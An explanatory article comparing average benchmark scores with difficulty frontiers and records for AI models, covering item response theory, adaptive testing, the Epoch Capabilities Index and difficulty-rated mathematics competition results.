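# Measuring the hardest problem an AI model can solve, compared with its average score

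## What an average score leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI models, such as medical exam questions, competition mathematics or software faults to repair. Testers usually report the percentage of problems that a model solved. Some instead report how difficult the problems can get before the model fails more often than it succeeds, or the hardest problem it has solved at least once. These measures tend to rise together, but two models with the same percentage may differ a good deal in the hardest problems they can solve.

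### The terms

An *item* is one problem or task in a test. A *run* is one attempt by a model at an item or the whole test. Most AI models answer with some randomness, so the same model can solve an item on one run and miss it on the next. Its *success rate* on the item is the share of runs that succeed. A model can also have a success rate on a group of items. For example, if it gets 15 of 20 similar items right, its success rate on the group is 75%.

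The *average score* is the share of a test's items that a model solves. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure, in which the tester gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then takes the mean. The result depends on how many items the model solved but not on which ones, although they note that solving a difficult item is not the same achievement as solving an easy one.

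For the remaining measures, someone must first sort the items by difficulty. Plotting a model's success rate against difficulty gives its *success curve*, which normally starts high on easy items and falls as the items get harder. (*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), an early application of the idea to AI systems, calls it the "agent characteristic curve".) The *difficulty frontier* is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a stated level, often 50%. The *record* is the hardest item that a model has solved at least once. The term can also refer to the hardest item that any model has solved.

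If a model's 50% frontier is at level 4 of a difficulty scale, the model solves about half of the items at that level, a larger share of easier items, and a smaller share of harder ones. People easily misread this to mean that the model solves everything up to level 4, or at least most items at level 4.

### Two models with the same average

Two imaginary models each attempt every problem once on a test of 100 problems, divided into five bands of 20 from easiest to hardest.

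| Band | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 20 (100%) | 16 (80%) |
| 2 | 19 (95%) | 14 (70%) |
| 3 | 15 (75%) | 12 (60%) |
| 4 | 6 (30%) | 10 (50%) |
| 5 (hardest) | 0 (0%) | 8 (40%) |
| Whole test | 60% | 60% |

Model A's success rate stays near 100% in the first two bands, then falls to 75% in the third, 30% in the fourth, and zero in the fifth. Model B's success rate starts at 80% and falls ten points with each band.

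A model's 50% frontier is the difficulty at which its curve crosses 50%. B's curve crosses exactly at band 4. A's curve is above 50% at band 3 and below it at band 4, and a straight line between those two points crosses 50% at 25/45 of the way, or about band 3.6. So B's frontier is higher by a little under half a band. This calculation assumes that the bands are evenly spaced, which is fine for an invented example but can't be assumed for a real test.

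That order depends on the chosen success rate. At 80%, A's frontier is 2.75 and B's is only 1. The curves cross at a success rate of about 56%. A has the higher frontier at any rate above that and B at any rate below it, so a frontier is not very informative without its success rate.

Models A and B have the same average score, but B has solved problems in band 5, while A has solved none above band 4. On the 40 easiest problems, A makes one mistake and B makes ten, so A is a much better choice for routine work.

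A's zero in band 5 of the table doesn't prove that A can't solve those problems, because a model with a one-in-ten chance on each would still miss all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20). B's eight successes could mean that it always solves those eight problems and never the other twelve, or that it has a 40% chance on every problem in the band and would probably solve a different set on a second run. One run per problem can't distinguish these cases, but ten runs could, because B would still have solved only eight problems in the first case and would have solved nearly all 20 at least once in the second.

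Splitting a test into bands also makes each result less precise, because each band contains fewer problems. The standard error (the typical size of the chance error) on an average of 60% over 100 problems is about 5 percentage points. On a success rate of 40% over 20 problems it is about 11, which is more than the difference between B's results in bands 4 and 5. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) recommend this kind of breakdown but warn that a pattern in a small slice of the data may be due to chance.

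### The average depends on the mix of problems

A and B tie at 60% only because the five bands are the same size. Written out, the average score is

average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + w₄p₄ + w₅p₅

where each p is the model's success rate in a band and each w is that band's share of the test, here 0.2. The p's depend on the model, but the w's are up to whoever put the test together.

If the designer doubles the hardest band by adding 20 problems of the same kind, and both models succeed on them at the same rate as before, A solves 60 of 120 (50%) and B solves 68 (56.7%). If the designer doubles the easiest band instead, A solves 80 of 120 (66.7%) and B solves 76 (63.3%). B leads by almost seven points on the first version of the test and A leads by more than three on the second, though neither model has changed. A designer could give A any average from 0% to 100%, and B any average from 40% to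 80%, by changing the mix of problems.

The success curves stay where they were throughout, and so do the 50% frontiers, at 3.6 and 4. (The records stay put in this example as well, though in practice a longer list of hard problems gives a model more chances to set a new one.)

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make the same argument with a real model, Llama-3.1-405B, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The model averages 62% on a set of about 3,800 questions that mainly demand knowledge of natural science. They point out that if the 699 hardest questions were repeated 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the 50% point of the success curve would stay at 4.3, on a scale whose top level covers everything from 5 upwards. In their view, an average depends on both the model and the test, so it should not be treated as a property of the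 model alone.

The mix of items in a test can also vary in ways other than difficulty. Burnell and colleagues discuss a system that classified photographs of faces as male or female and made far more errors on women with darker skin than on men with lighter skin. If it were tested again on light-skinned faces only, its accuracy would rise sharply with no change in the system.

If the mix of problems in a test resembles the mix in someone's work, the average score is a good simple forecast of how much of that work the model will get right. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on exactly these questions, from "generalized accuracy", the expected score on the wider population of similar questions. Estimating generalized accuracy requires knowing which population the questions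 represent. For many benchmarks this is unclear, because designers often choose questions that current models fail. Choosing questions this way is sensible for building a test that lasts, but it makes them a poor sample of anyone's work.

Comparisons over time have the same problem. Suppose A's successor scores 65%. It may have solved the one problem A missed in band 2 and four of those A missed in band 3, which would make it a more reliable version of the same model. Or it may have solved five problems in band 5, where A solved none. The average is the same in both cases, but most people would call only the second a new capability.

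### Three questions

The average score measures how often a model succeeds on one particular mix of problems. The difficulty frontier measures how hard a problem the model can handle at a chosen success rate, and the record shows what the model has solved at least once.

Which of these matters depends on how much harm a failure does. Someone who wants a model to fill in forms unsupervised needs a high success rate on easy items and can ignore the hardest problem it has solved. A mathematician who can check a proof quickly might accept nine failures for one success, and for that purpose B is the better model.

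The record can also hint at what models will soon be able to do. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), an analysis of a very hard mathematics benchmark by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, treats the score on a single run as the right figure for anybody who wants to use a model now. For the near future, it looks at the problems that any model has solved on any run. The reasoning is that if current models can produce the right ideas at all, future models are more likely to produce them reliably.

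That seems right to me-too arithmetic aside only where guessing does not pay.

The inference holds only on tests where a lucky guess is very unlikely, such as FrontierMath, whose answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guessed at random would answer about 94% of the items correctly at least once in ten runs. Additional runs can also raise the record but never lower it, so it means little unless the tester states how many there were.

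### Where difficulty labels come from

Both the frontier and the record require a difficulty label on every item, and testers usually get these labels in one of three ways. Experts can rate the items, as the olympiad coach Evan Chen does in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025). His scale runs from 0 to about 50 in steps of five, and he warns that the ratings are subjective. Testers can also time skilled people on the tasks. METR, an AI evaluation organisation, uses such times in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to report the task length at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. Finally, testers can count how many models fail each item. *Think Smart, Not Hard* (2025) does this with four models, and item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, is a more refined version of the same approach.

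These difficulty labels may disagree. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) observes that difficulty depends on who attempts the task. For example, a problem that takes a person all afternoon may be easy for most models.

### Ceilings

As models improve, a test reaches its *ceiling*, the point beyond which too few unsolved items remain to tell strong models apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the test seems to allow. If the top models have similar but low scores, the paper calls this stagnation instead, because later models' scores may well differ again.

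A test can be too easy to locate a model's 50% frontier even when the model's average has plenty of room to rise. Suppose model C solves 18, 16, 14, 13 and 11 of the 20 problems in each of the five bands. Its average is 72%, which leaves 28 points of room. But C still solves 55% of the problems in the hardest band, so its 50% frontier lies somewhere beyond band 5, and we can only guess how far. (Its 80% frontier can be measured, at band 2.) The record can reach the top band at an even lower average. For example, B averages only 60% but has already solved problems there.

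The choice of measure can change a decision about safety. Suppose a dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, is about as hard as the problems in band 5. A has never solved anything that difficult, but B solves two in five, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Some developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. To show that a model is below a threshold, they need a test hard enough that the model doesn't score near the maximum. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) predicts that, at the current rate of progress, by the middle of 2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

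## Item response theory and the information in a total score

Counting how many models fail an item gives a rough measure of its difficulty, but the count depends on which models tried it. Item response theory (IRT) addresses this by estimating the difficulty of the items and the ability of the models together, from a table of right and wrong answers. The simplest version of IRT gives a model no extra credit for solving hard problems, though many people assume it does. More elaborate versions give extra credit for items that better separate stronger models from weaker ones, which hard items may or may not do.

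### Three formulas

The simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for each AI model, its ability θ, and one for each item, its difficulty b. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) uses it in the standard form, where the chance that the AI model solves the item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model's chance of solving an item depends only on the gap between the model's ability and the item's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when the item is one unit easier than the model's ability, 95% when it is three units easier, and 4.7% when it is three units harder. Each one-unit increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

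A model has an even chance of solving an item whose difficulty equals the model's ability, so ability on this scale equals the 50% difficulty frontier. The 80% frontier is 1.39 units lower for every model, because success curves under the Rasch formula all have the same shape and differ only in position, so they never cross. The curves of the imaginary models A and B, which each solved 60 of 100 problems, do cross, so the formula can't describe both well.

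The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, for each item:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

An item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a is 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of solving it. If a is 0.5, the same model has a 62% chance. If a is near zero, strong models solve the item hardly more often than weak ones do, sometimes because the answer key is wrong.

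The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for success without the relevant ability:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, c might be about 0.25. The chance of success at θ = b is then 62.5%, halfway between 25% and 100%.

### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

The analyst starts out knowing neither the models' abilities nor the items' difficulties. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, describe a common way to estimate both. The method starts with rough guesses. It holds the item parameters fixed and finds the abilities that make the observed answers most probable, then holds the abilities fixed and does the same for the item parameters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

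The method accounts for which models attempted each item. If only strong models tried an item and half of them failed, the fit will give it a higher difficulty than an item that half of the weak models failed. Once the item parameters have been estimated, the analyst can keep them fixed and estimate a new model's ability from its own answers.

The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them, and so the predictions, unchanged. In the two-parameter model the unit is arbitrary too, since doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all discriminations gives the same predictions. The analyst has to choose a unit and a zero, for instance by setting the average model's ability to 0.

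### Why the Rasch model ignores which items a model solved

Suppose a model attempts a set of items. Write x = 1 for each item it solves and x = 0 for each item it misses. Under the Rasch model, the probability of answer x on an item of difficulty b is

exp(x(θ − b)) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

If the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the probability of the whole set is the product of these terms. As a function of θ, this product is the likelihood:

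L(θ) = exp(rθ) × exp(−Σxb) / Π(1 + exp(θ − b))

Here r is the number of items solved, Σ adds over the items and Π multiplies over them. The first factor contains the ability θ and r. The denominator contains θ and the difficulty of every item the model attempted, solved or not. Only the middle factor depends on *which* items the model solved, and it doesn't contain θ. It therefore multiplies the likelihood of every possible ability by the same amount, which leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged.

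The total score r is a sufficient statistic for θ, meaning that the individual answers add no information about ability given r and the list of items. The most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of solved items, ΣP, equals r.

Suppose the five bands of 20 problems have difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Models A and B both solved 60 problems, so both get an ability of 0.59. The formula predicts that a model of that ability will solve about 19, 17, 13, 8 and 4 problems in successive bands. A solved 20, 19, 15, 6 and 0, a steeper fall than predicted, and B solved 16, 14, 12, 10 and 8, a shallower one. These departures are evidence that the Rasch model fits A and B badly, but they don't change either ability estimate.

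B gets no extra credit for its eight successes in the hardest band because its failures on easier items offset them. Each answer pulls the ability estimate up or down, with a strength equal to the slope of the log probability of that answer with respect to ability. If P is the probability of solving the item, a success pulls up by 1 − P and a failure pulls down by P. Suppose one item is three units below a model's ability and another is three units above it. Solving the hard item pulls the estimate up by 0.95, but missing the easy one pulls it down by 0.95. The more likely result, solving the easy item and missing the hard one, gives pulls of +0.05 and −0.05, which also cancel. A success on a hard item is strong evidence of ability, but if two models have equal totals on the same test, the one with more hard successes must also have more failures on easier items.

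All of this applies only when the models take the same items. On different tests, item difficulty matters a great deal. A model that solves half of a set of items at difficulty 2 has an ability of 2, and one that solves half of a set at difficulty 0 has an ability of 0.

### What the weights are in the larger models

In the two-parameter model, exp(rθ) becomes exp(θΣax). The total number of solved items gives way to a weighted total, in which each solved item counts for its discrimination. Difficulty still has no part in the weight. The most likely ability satisfies

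Σa(x − P) = 0

so the model's weighted total must equal the weighted total that the formula predicts.

Either A or B can rank higher, depending on the choice of discriminations. The table below gives their abilities for the same answers in three cases. In the second row, the discriminations of the five bands, from easiest to hardest, are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 1.5. In the third row, the order is reversed.

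| Discriminations | Ability of A | Ability of B |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 (Rasch) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Higher for hard items | 0.69 | 1.14 |
| Higher for easy items | 0.50 | −0.21 |

B's success on hard problems helps it only if hard problems separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than easy problems do. If easy problems separate them more sharply, B falls well behind with the same answers.

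Takayama and Shimizu found the effect of these weights in real data from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option, rather than marking it right or wrong. On the high school government questions, models with similar unweighted averages had different abilities, and the differences partly followed model family. When they weighted the averages by discrimination, the separate bands of models nearly merged into one curve. They point out that this follows from the equation above, so it isn't evidence that the families are alike.

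With a guessing floor, harder questions get less weight at a given ability, which is the opposite of what most people expect. Let L be the chance of success from ability alone, given by the two-parameter formula, and let P be the full chance, including guessing. Changing an answer from wrong to right shifts the pull on the ability estimate by a × L/P, where L/P is the probability that a correct answer came from ability rather than a guess.

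With a discrimination of 1 and a floor of 0.25, the weight is 0.99 for an item three units easier than the model's ability, 0.80 for one at its own level, and 0.17 for one three units harder. About five in six of the model's correct answers on items that hard are guesses, so a single correct answer on a very hard multiple-choice question gets little weight.

### Testing the claim that IRT rewards hard problems

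Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, give an example that seems to support the common view. They fitted the three-parameter model to the answers of more than 3,000 language models on five well-known tests. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test among the five, two models had the same accuracy, 0.833, but abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The researchers sorted the items into ten groups, from easiest to hardest. The model with the higher ability did better in groups six to nine, while the other did better in groups one to four.

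Li and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the harder items were more discriminating, and that a correct answer to a difficult item is strong evidence of high ability, while a correct answer to an easy one is expected. Only the first reason can explain the gap, because the second is just as true under the Rasch model, which would have given the two AI models equal ability estimates. The guessing floor probably made the gap smaller, since it reduces the weight of the items that are hardest for a model. The gap therefore depends on the harder items being more discriminating, which is a fact about WinoGrande and the models used for the fit.

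The MMLU results show that hard items don't always discriminate well. Takayama and Shimizu fitted each subject separately. The three subjects with the lowest average discrimination were high school mathematics, abstract algebra and college mathematics, at 0.16 to 0.24. They were also hard, with median item difficulties between 1.2 and 2.3. The three most discriminating subjects averaged about 1.9, and their median difficulties were all close to −0.9. In high school mathematics, 121 of the 270 items had a fitted discrimination of zero, so answering them correctly had no effect on estimated ability. These results rule out the general claim that hard items discriminate better, but they don't prove that hard items discriminate worse within a single test, because they compare subjects that each have their own scale.

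The weights seem to carry real information. Li and colleagues split each test at random into halves and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for ability. The difference was much larger between related tests. The correlation between rankings on college and high school chemistry was 0.439 for accuracy and 0.904 for ability. They report that between 23% and 31% of models moved by more than ten places when ability replaced accuracy, but ten places is only a third of one percent of a list of 3,000, and accuracy and ability still had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 on the two tests in question.

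### How much an item measures

Fisher information is the usual measure of how precisely an item can locate an AI model's ability. Under the Rasch model it equals P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer, so it is highest when the outcome is most uncertain, at P = 1/2.

| Item's difficulty relative to the model's ability | Chance of success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0.25 |
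| 1 unit harder | 27% | 0.197 |
| 2 units harder | 12% | 0.105 |
| 3 units harder | 4.7% | 0.045 |
| 4 units harder | 1.8% | 0.018 |

Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred items at the model's own level give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2, while a hundred items three units harder give only 4.5 and a standard error of 0.47. Matching the precision of the first hundred would take about 550 of the harder items.

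The reason is that improvement barely changes a model's score on items that are far too hard for it. If the model's ability rises by half a unit, its expected score rises from 50 to 62 on the first set but only from about 5 to 8 on the harder set. Very easy items have the same defect, a form of ceiling effect, because P(1 − P) is the same when the chance of a correct answer, P, is 95% as when it is 5%.

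Adding a discrimination parameter, a, changes the information to a²P(1 − P). Raising a from 1 to 2 quadruples the information at the item's own level, to 1, but narrows the range over which the item is useful. Three units away, this item gives 0.01, less than a Rasch item. Guessing lowers the information. With a guessing floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1, an item at the model's level gives 0.15, and one three units above it gives about 0.006.

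Anyone who designs a test with a fixed number of questions therefore has to choose between precision and range. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty measure a narrow range of ability precisely, while questions of widely different difficulty cover a wide range but give noisy results at each level. A very hard question isn't a good way to locate a model's ability, but it can still be worth asking if someone needs to know whether the model can solve that particular problem.

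### Adaptive testing

Choosing questions during the test can avoid much of this compromise. In adaptive testing, which educational testers developed for people, a program starts with a question of medium difficulty and estimates the model's ability from the answer. It then asks the unused question that gives the most information at that estimate, updates the estimate, and repeats. The next question is usually harder after a right answer and easier after a wrong one. The test ends after a set number of questions or when the standard error of the estimate is small enough.

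Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on language models in training. They fitted a separate two-parameter IRT model to each of six benchmarks, using the published answers of 102 language models. Then they tested six other language models, using between 61 and 94 versions of each saved during training. To see which part of the method mattered, they compared it with two alternatives that used randomly chosen questions, one reporting the average score and the other an IRT ability.

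They judged each method partly by how well a version's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another for the same skill. They also measured how much the results varied from one saved version to the next. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

| Measure | Questions | Random questions, average score | Random questions, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
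| | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation during training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 100 questions, most of the improvement in predicting rank came from replacing the average score with an ability estimate, while most of the improvement in steadiness came from choosing questions adaptively. With 500 questions, the three methods predicted rank almost equally well, but the adaptive results were still about twice as steady. An average score over many questions is therefore a decent guide to rank, and adaptive testing is most worthwhile when questions are expensive to run or a developer wants to see small changes.

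The method also gave more information about a model that had become almost too good for a test. In the last 30% of one model's training, its average score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fluctuated around the same level, while its ability estimate from the same number of questions kept rising. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test as soon as the estimate was precise enough, it took about 20 questions early in one model's training and more than 80 midway through, so no single test length would have suited both.

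Li and colleagues' system works similarly but picks at random among the five most informative questions to avoid overusing one type. On HellaSwag, it used an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions, and its ability estimates differed from the full-test estimates by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions. The gain was much smaller on WinoGrande, where the error was 0.155 with 70 chosen questions and 0.167 with 100 random ones.

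### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Adaptive testing still requires every model to draw from the same set of questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, compares models that may have no test in common. It applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope plays the part of discrimination, and according to Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, it reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because models go from failing most of them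 to solving most of them within a short range of capability.

The index puts tests of different difficulty on one scale by using the models that took more than one. Suppose that model P takes only an easy benchmark and scores 50%, model R takes only a hard one and scores 73%, and model Q takes both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0, P's capability is 0 and Q's is 2. Since Q scored 50% on the hard benchmark, its difficulty is also 2. R's score of 73% puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 3, which is three units above P even though P and R took no test in common.

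Ho and colleagues did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 needed to fill the whole table. There are now 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI fixes the zero and unit of the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

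ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model's ECI must rise by about 13 points for its expected score to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so the same improvement takes about 35 points. At an ECI of 174, the formula predicts a score of over 99% on ARC-AGI and about 91% on WeirdML, which means that WeirdML could still measure some further progress but ARC-AGI could measure almost none.

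Epoch AI explains the index by saying that performance on harder benchmarks is "more informative about general capability". This is true for the strongest models because they score near 100% on the easier benchmarks, where even a large difference in capability hardly changes the score. But it is false for weak models such as GPT and GPT-2, which Ho and colleagues note would both score zero on FrontierMath although GPT-2 is much more capable.

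Ho and colleagues originally fitted the formula by least squares, which weights each benchmark in proportion to its slope times μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's predicted score. A benchmark near the model's own level therefore has the most influence. The current version allows for smaller random variation near 0% and 100%, and for different amounts of noise in each benchmark. When the noise is small, a benchmark's weight is roughly its slope divided by the square of its noise level. Difficulty is not itself the weight in either version, but a hard benchmark raises a model's index more than an easy one when the model gets the same score on both. An average over different tests lacks this adjustment for difficulty.

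*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, notes that for the index, Epoch AI takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as the amount of reasoning effort. The index therefore describes models at their best settings, which may cost more to run than most users will pay.

Epoch AI has also changed how it expresses uncertainty. Its new fit, which Barry describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives a range of plausible values for each model. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores outside that range give little information about its position. The intervals can be several points wide. For two models from spring 2025, Epoch AI has published overlapping 90% intervals: 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3.

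A deeper doubt concerns the size of the gaps between models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that they come from the assumed shape of the curve. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, because the logistic formula makes it so. Other curves can fit the scores about as well and would give different gaps. If an analyst assumes only that higher capability means a higher score, the data fix the order of the models and nothing more. I think of this as a limit on claims about speed rather than on comparisons:

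 the index is good evidence that one model is stronger than another, and much weaker evidence that progress has sped up by a particular amount. Lewis allows that a different curve would leave the broad picture much the same. METR's time horizons rest on a related formula, but as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, observe, they tie ability to human working time. The index gives up those readable units so that it can combine many kinds of benchmark.

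### Calibrating items on too few models

Every result so far depends on good estimates of the items' difficulty and discrimination. In educational testing, these estimates come from large samples of people. AI evaluations often have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, and Takayama and Shimizu warn that item estimates from so few can be much less precise. Running the same model many times reduces the noise in that model's results but doesn't add a new test taker.

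In their simulations, which used between 25 and 1,000 models, the error in the item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models once there were at least 100. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models. Fewer models are needed when the data include the probability that each model gives to the correct answer. Starting from 100 models with right-or-wrong answers, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with right-or-wrong answers. This result assumes that both kinds of data measure the same thing, and many reasoning models don't provide such probabilities.

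The shortage is worst for the hardest items. A model's answer gives P(1 − P) of information about an item's difficulty, just as it does about the model's ability. Suppose that 100 models of equal and known ability attempt two items under the Rasch model. If half of them solve the first item, the standard error of its difficulty is 0.2. If only two solve the second, the standard error is about 0.7, and reducing it to 0.2 would take nearly 1,300 models.

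If no model has solved an item, the likelihood keeps rising as its difficulty b increases. The answers therefore set no upper limit on b, and any finite estimate comes from the analyst's prior assumptions. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives effectively the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of their 102 models solved. A new model better than all of those would soon reach these items, and the test could no longer distinguish the harder ones from the easier ones. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the items regularly as new results come in. Ho and colleagues see a similar weakness in the capabilities index. Few models have done well on the newest benchmarks, so the difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are very uncertain and probably too high.

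Discrimination is even harder to estimate from a small sample, and a poor estimate of it can make the difficulty estimate inaccurate too. Takayama and Shimizu calculate difficulty by dividing one fitted number by another that is proportional to discrimination, so when discrimination is near zero, a tiny change in it can change the difficulty a lot.

More elaborate statistical models need even more data. Li and colleagues found that an earlier system, TinyBenchmarks, which estimated up to 15 separate abilities from 395 AI models, fitted the answers very badly on all five tests. Their own fit, with one ability per test and more than 3,000 AI models, was acceptable or good on all five, but it was less accurate for newer models. They fitted the items of ARC, a science test, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and then tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability was between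 0.126 and 0.162, depending on when the test stopped, compared with 0.084 to 0.120 for models drawn at random from the same pool as the calibration set.

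## Tests sorted by difficulty, from school competitions to research mathematics

Item response theory needs answers from many models. Testers who don't have them can ask experts to sort the items into difficulty levels beforehand, then report a model's success rate at each level. The MATH dataset has 12,500 competition problems, sorted into levels from 1 to 5. Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* uses only the 1,324 test problems in the top level, which leaves strong models more room to improve but omits their success rates at the lower levels. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of school mathematics competitions covered nearly the full range of difficulty, from routine exam questions to problems that hardly any contestant solves.

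### Joining two rating scales

The problems come from three contests. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions, roughly in order of difficulty, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) each have six problems over two days and require full proofs. Each proof earns up to 7 points, so a perfect score on either olympiad is 42.

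Most of the results came from MathArena, a project that tests language models on recent competitions. Epoch AI used only contests held in 2025, because models may have seen older problems and their solutions in training. *MathArena* (2025) found evidence that this had happened with the 2024 AIME.

Epoch AI had to combine two rating scales to cover all three contests. The first comes from the Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for competitions. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, it runs from 1, an easy word problem, to 10, about as hard as school competitions have ever been. The scale rates each question by its position in the contest, so question 14 gets the same rating on every AIME.

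The second is Evan Chen's Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which rates individual olympiad problems. Chen defines the ratings mostly by how IMO contestants would fare. At a rating of 15, students from the ten strongest countries should solve the problem comfortably. At 25, some members of those teams could have trouble, and at 40, no country should get full marks. Fewer than about five contestants solve a problem rated 50. Epoch AI used these ratings to divide the olympiad problems among levels 7, 8 and 9.

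| Level | Problems | Best results in the 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AIME 1–3 | Above 95% |
| 3 | AIME 4–6 | Above 95% |
| 4 | AIME 7–10 | Above 95% |
| 5 | AIME 11–13 | Above 95% |
| 6 | AIME 14–15 | 69% |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 5–15 | Some model had solved each problem |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 20–35 | Some model had solved each problem |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO, MOHS 40–50 | No model had solved any |

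Epoch AI left out level 1, which none of the contests covers, and level 10, which is for problems too hard even for very hard competitions.

Nobody has shown that the steps between these levels are equal, so a frontier of 6.5 would have no clear meaning. The ratings also describe difficulty for well-trained students. Chen assumes they know the standard theorems, and he rates a problem higher when its details are long and easy to get wrong, even if it needs no clever idea. A model may find such a problem easier than its rating suggests.

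### Reading the results level by level

GPT-5 had the top score at level 6 (69%) and scored at least 67% at level 7. The best public models' 80% frontier was therefore between levels 5 and 6, and their 50% frontier was above level 7. The record across all models was at level 8.

There is less evidence at the higher levels. Level 6 had only four AIME problems, and MathArena had evaluated five problems at level 7. Level 8 had four problems, two from the USAMO and two from the IMO. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy had solved the two USAMO problems in an internal run, and several experimental models solved the two IMO problems. Level 9 had two problems, one from each olympiad, and nobody had published results for those experimental models on the USAMO problem. The best result there was half a point out of 7, which MathArena gave o3-mini for a solution that started in roughly the right direction.

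The 2025 IMO shows why a total score may not identify the hardest problem a model can solve. Google DeepMind (2025) entered an experimental Deep Think model for official grading, and it solved five of the six problems, for 35 points or 83%. It solved all three problems at level 7 and both at level 8, but missed the one at level 9. In a separate essay, Epoch AI argued that the contest had revealed little about progress. An IMO usually has a more even spread of difficulty, but this time five problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. A model whose limit fell anywhere in that gap would have scored 83%.

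Public models did much worse on the same paper. MathArena's first evaluation put all of them below 40%.

### Solved at least once

GPT-5's 69% at level 6 represents 11 successes in 16 runs, with four runs on each of the four problems. It solved every problem at least once. Epoch AI concluded that the model fell short of 100% because it lacked reliability rather than capability.

One correct answer on the AIME is fairly strong evidence that a model can solve the problem, since a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. But faulty reasoning can also produce the correct number, which is one reason to test models on proofs as well.

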